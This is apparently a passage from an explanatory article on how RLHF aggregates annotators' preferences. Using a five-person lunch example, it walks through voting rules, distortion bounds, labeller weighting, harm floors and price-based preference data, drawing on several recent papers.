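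If the original model suggested meal *y* with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the ideal result of the third step is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$$

where *s* is how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the annotators compare only pizza and Thai, and pizza wins 57% of the time. The best fit puts pizza's reward 0.29 above Thai's. If the original model suggested each meal half the time, the trained model suggests pizza 57% of the time when *s* is 1 and 95% of the time when *s* is 10. Hard optimisation can therefore turn a nearly even split among annotators into near-certainty.

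### Pooling comparisons is a form of voting

With unlimited data and a separate reward for each meal, the second step ranks meals by how often each one beats an alternative drawn at random from the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because each meal's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the best fit, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. This win rate is the meal's Borda score, named after the voting rule that gave pizza and Thai 7 points each in the earlier discussion of Arrow's theorem.

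The result depends on *b*, the consistency of people's choices in the Bradley-Terry formula. The table assumes that *b* is the same for everyone and that each pair of meals comes up equally often:

| | Pizza's win rate against Thai | Pizza's overall win rate | Thai's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.1 (noisy choices) | 45% | 51% | 59% |
| *b* = 1 (fairly consistent choices) | 57% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
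| Perfectly consistent choices | 60% | 70% | 70% |

When choices are noisy, Thai wins, as it does when the assistant adds up the scores. When choices are fairly consistent, pizza wins, as it does in a vote. If *b* is small, the share of comparisons that pizza wins against Thai is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{4} \times \text{average gap}$$

The average gap in favour of pizza is (3 + 3 + 3 − 10 − 10)/5, or −2.2, so Dev's strong preference lowers the share more than Ana's mild one raises it. As *b* grows, everyone starts to pick their favourite almost every time. Dev can't choose Thai more than 100% of the time, so his extra intensity stops making a difference.

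Pizza and Thai tie when *b* is about 0.53, and Ana then picks pizza five times out of six. Real annotators may be about that inconsistent. In the small study that showed people the same chatbot answers twice, they seemed to pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. So real training data probably reflects some intensity, though nobody designed the procedure to capture it. A developer who trains annotators to be more consistent may reduce how much intensity the data reflects.

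Noise in people's choices conveys intensity correctly only if everyone is equally noisy. If everyone chooses as carefully as Ana did in the earlier example (*b* = 0.37), pizza wins 46% of comparisons with Thai. If Dev's group instead chooses as carelessly as Dev did there (*b* = 0.11), pizza wins 55%, though nobody's preferences have changed.

The result also depends on which meals are compared. If *b* is 1 and the developer adds a second, almost identical salad, Thai's overall win rate rises to 76% and pizza's to only 72%, because Thai does better against salads. Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially likely with language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

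Many developers also replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. This is closer to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. At a *b* of 1, pizza's narrow lead over Thai would become two wins to one, and the rewards would no longer reflect how close the split was.

Real reward models also can't give every answer its own reward, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a simple reward model rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The voting rule is therefore an idealised description of RLHF.

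### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

If the model suggests pizza, the annotators' average utility is 3. If it suggests Thai, the average is 5.2, which is 1.73 times as high. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this ratio can get. They define a training method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained model}}$$

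A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible. Gölz and colleagues scale utilities between 0 and 1 and write β for the consistency of people's choices. A *b* of 1 on the lunch table's scale of 0 to 10 corresponds to a β of 10 on their scale.

They prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

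however many users take part. For a β of 10, this is 5. The reason is the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. For someone who is almost indifferent, each extra point of preference changes the chance of choosing an option by about 25 percentage points. For someone with a gap of 10, the chance is about 50 points above even, which is only 5 percentage points for each point of preference. A weak preference can therefore count for five times as much, point for point, as the strongest possible one.

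This can hide the best answer. Suppose 48 users in every 1,000 score one special answer at 10 and everything else at 0, while the other 952 score the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.48, about five times the 0.095 of any other. But when it is compared with another answer, the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time, so it wins about half the time overall. Any two of the other answers also split the population about 50–50, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special.

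This problem would disappear if the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the gap, because each win rate would then reveal the average gap exactly. Asking each person more than once can also help. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. If people answered the same question twice, those in the indifferent population would give the same answer only half the time, while those in the divided one would almost always do so. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences.

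Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the rewards. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of pooled comparisons. Such a mix must at least tie with the mix that has the highest average utility, and when β is 10, a tie can hide at most a fivefold difference. Nash learning therefore achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. If RLHF is free to move as far as it likes from the original model, the known limits are:

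| β | Best guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice that of Nash learning. These are worst-case figures, so Nash learning needn't do better in any particular case. With a *b* of 1, Nash learning would also suggest pizza, because pizza beats both other meals in direct comparisons. If the second salad were added, RLHF would switch to Thai, which has the higher average utility, while Nash learning would still suggest pizza.

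Gölz and colleagues note that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to users' choices between chatbots. In the worst case, the top-ranked chatbot could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

### When the comparisons don't match the model

RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Take three answers, with utilities from 0 to 10 and a *b* of 1:

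| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 users in 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 user in 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the original model almost never gives answer C, so training can only shift it between A and B. A is about 100 times as good as B on average. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the rewards for A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C in about 10 of every 10,000 comparisons, because one user strongly prefers it, and A beats C in about 6. If C appears more than about 1,100 times as often as A or B, RLHF gives B the higher reward and trains the model to choose it. Gölz and colleagues use a similar example to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, but Nash learning keeps its original guarantee.

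This failure requires a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the original model gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the earlier one, show that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with a cap on the rewards and find that, in a typical case, its distortion is roughly proportional to

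$$\beta \times B$$

where *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. Making an answer ten times more over-represented in the comparisons adds only 2.3 to *B*. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is proportional to β, so it is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

The two papers therefore agree about the mathematics, and how well RLHF performs depends on how developers collect their data. Developers who ask annotators to compare the current model's own answers are close to the favourable case, but those who reuse comparisons of another model's answers may not be. Even in the favourable case, RLHF is only nearly as good as comparisons allow, which can still mean losing four-fifths of the achievable average utility if β is 10.

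Developers can avoid some of this loss by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model that adjusts its answers to the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or people with children. They prove that it can achieve Nash learning's guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and training can move the model far enough to give that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

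They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six groups, the best available average utility was 1.08 times what their method delivered and 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered. The ratio for choosing a coffee at random was 1.12, so Nash learning, which trained on the whole population, served that group worse than random choice did. This is a good argument for adapting to groups when people can have different coffees, but it doesn't help when everyone has to share one lunch. The test also assumes that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

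### Answering as a random labeller would

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe RLHF differently, as producing a model that chooses between two answers with exactly the probability that the fitted formula predicts, instead of nearly always giving the answer with the higher reward. In the lunch example, this is the trained model with *s* = 1, which suggests pizza 57% of the time. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as an answer's brevity and warmth, and that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators saw.

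Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same average welfare as they would get if, for each question, a labeller were drawn at random and the model gave the answer that labeller would choose. This is because the best fit matches the average features of the answers labellers chose. If labellers chose brief answers slightly more often than long ones, the model's answers will lean towards brevity by the same amount on average.

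If labellers are perfectly consistent, the training data reflects only the direction of each preference. The model suggests pizza 60% of the time and Thai 40%, and nobody can gain by exaggerating. If labellers are noisy, the data also reflects intensity, but they can always gain by exaggerating it. With five labellers and a *b* of 0.1, pizza wins 45% of pooled comparisons against Thai. If Ana picks pizza every time, its share rises to 54%. She does prefer pizza, so she only has to choose it more consistently than she naturally would.

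Counting only the direction of each preference removes that opportunity, but it can greatly harm a minority with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss. If the model suggests pizza 60% of the time instead of 50%, the three mild pizza lovers gain a total of 0.9 points and Dev and Eli lose 2, so the group is worse off than with a coin toss. If Dev's and Eli's gaps were 1,000 instead of 10, they would lose 200 points, and the model would still suggest pizza 60% of the time. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, drawing labellers at random can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable gain.

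Developers could do better by recording who gave each label. In the lunch example with a *b* of 1, counting each of Dev's and Eli's labels 1.5 times would reduce pizza's share against Thai from 57% to 48%. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can reach any weighted average of people's preferences by choosing how much weight to give each labeller on each question. But the pooled labels don't show who deserves more weight, so developers would need another source for that information.

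### Where people disagree in practice

To see how serious these problems are, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences to people's choices in four existing datasets:

| Dataset | How people mainly differ |
|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | Strength of preference |
| Where a charity should send donated food | Strength of preference |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash | Direction of preference |
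| Which chatbot answer is better | Direction of preference |

If people differ only in how strongly they hold their preferences, they pick the same side of every question, so a vote and a weighted sum give the same result. The worst case arises when a few people care intensely and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, and none of the datasets had this pattern. Drawing labellers at random therefore lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare.

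That is reassuring about these four subjects, but the researchers inferred strength of preference from how consistently each person chose, so some of the apparent differences in strength in the kidney and food datasets may be differences in attention. Many participants were also judging what should happen to other people, so a strong preference didn't mean they had much at stake.

The chatbot dataset contains the preferences of 2,387 annotators. Some of them would be worse off than with random answers under RLHF, under random labellers, and even under the model that maximises total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore suggest harm floors. A developer maximises total welfare but requires each person's welfare $U_n$ to stay above a limit $c_n$:

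$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge c_n \text{ for every } n$$

The solution is the same as for a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the chatbot data, raising the floors removed the worst harms but reduced average welfare. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

Some floors don't require comparing utility between people. A rule that nobody may do worse than with random answers means the same thing whether we measure Dev's utility in points or tenths of a point. So does a rule that nobody may lose more than 10% of the most they could gain. But maximising the welfare of the worst-off person requires a common unit.

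A floor works best when a model answers many kinds of questions, because someone who loses on one can gain on another. If the only question is whether to order pizza or Thai food, any choice other than a coin toss leaves someone below a floor of zero.

### Asking annotators for a price

Developers can ask about intensity directly instead of inferring it from noisy choices. Whitfill and Slocum first prove that comparisons alone aren't enough to choose the better model, even if only one person's preferences matter. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B does slightly better on two other questions, each improvement worth 0.2. B wins on two questions out of three, though A is far better overall. Someone who cared more about the two other questions than the medical one would produce the same labels. Any method that uses only the labels must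 choose the same model in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each pair, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that adding a price took them only 6 to 10% longer. Nobody paid anything, so the prices may not match what people would really pay.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One version used only which option each person preferred, and the other used the prices. On new examples, the version trained on prices predicted people's prices with 56% less squared error. It had an advantage because it was the only one trained to predict prices, but the result shows that the prices were more than noise.

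The training results are mixed but favour prices overall:

| Test | Directions only | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that labellers preferred overall, when two models differed on three questions | 83% | 90% |
| Preferred the better answer to new questions | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to answers with higher prices | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
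| Wins against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices barely changed how often the model got a question right, but it made the model better on questions that labellers considered important and worse on style. In a separate simulation, training on exact differences in reward produced 50% more average reward than training only on which response had the higher reward. This suggests how much intensity could help if people could report it perfectly, which real labellers can't.

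These results show that one person's intensities are useful for deciding which improvements matter most, but not that they can be weighed against another person's. Whitfill and Slocum say that they are trying to satisfy the developer's preferences and aren't addressing how to combine different people's preferences. They also normalise the variance of each labeller's prices, which would remove any difference in how much the labellers care overall.

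If the five colleagues priced their lunches in proportion to their original scores, pizza would again narrowly beat Thai under that normalisation. Dev and Eli would still not get Thai food, even though the assistant had asked everyone how strongly they felt.
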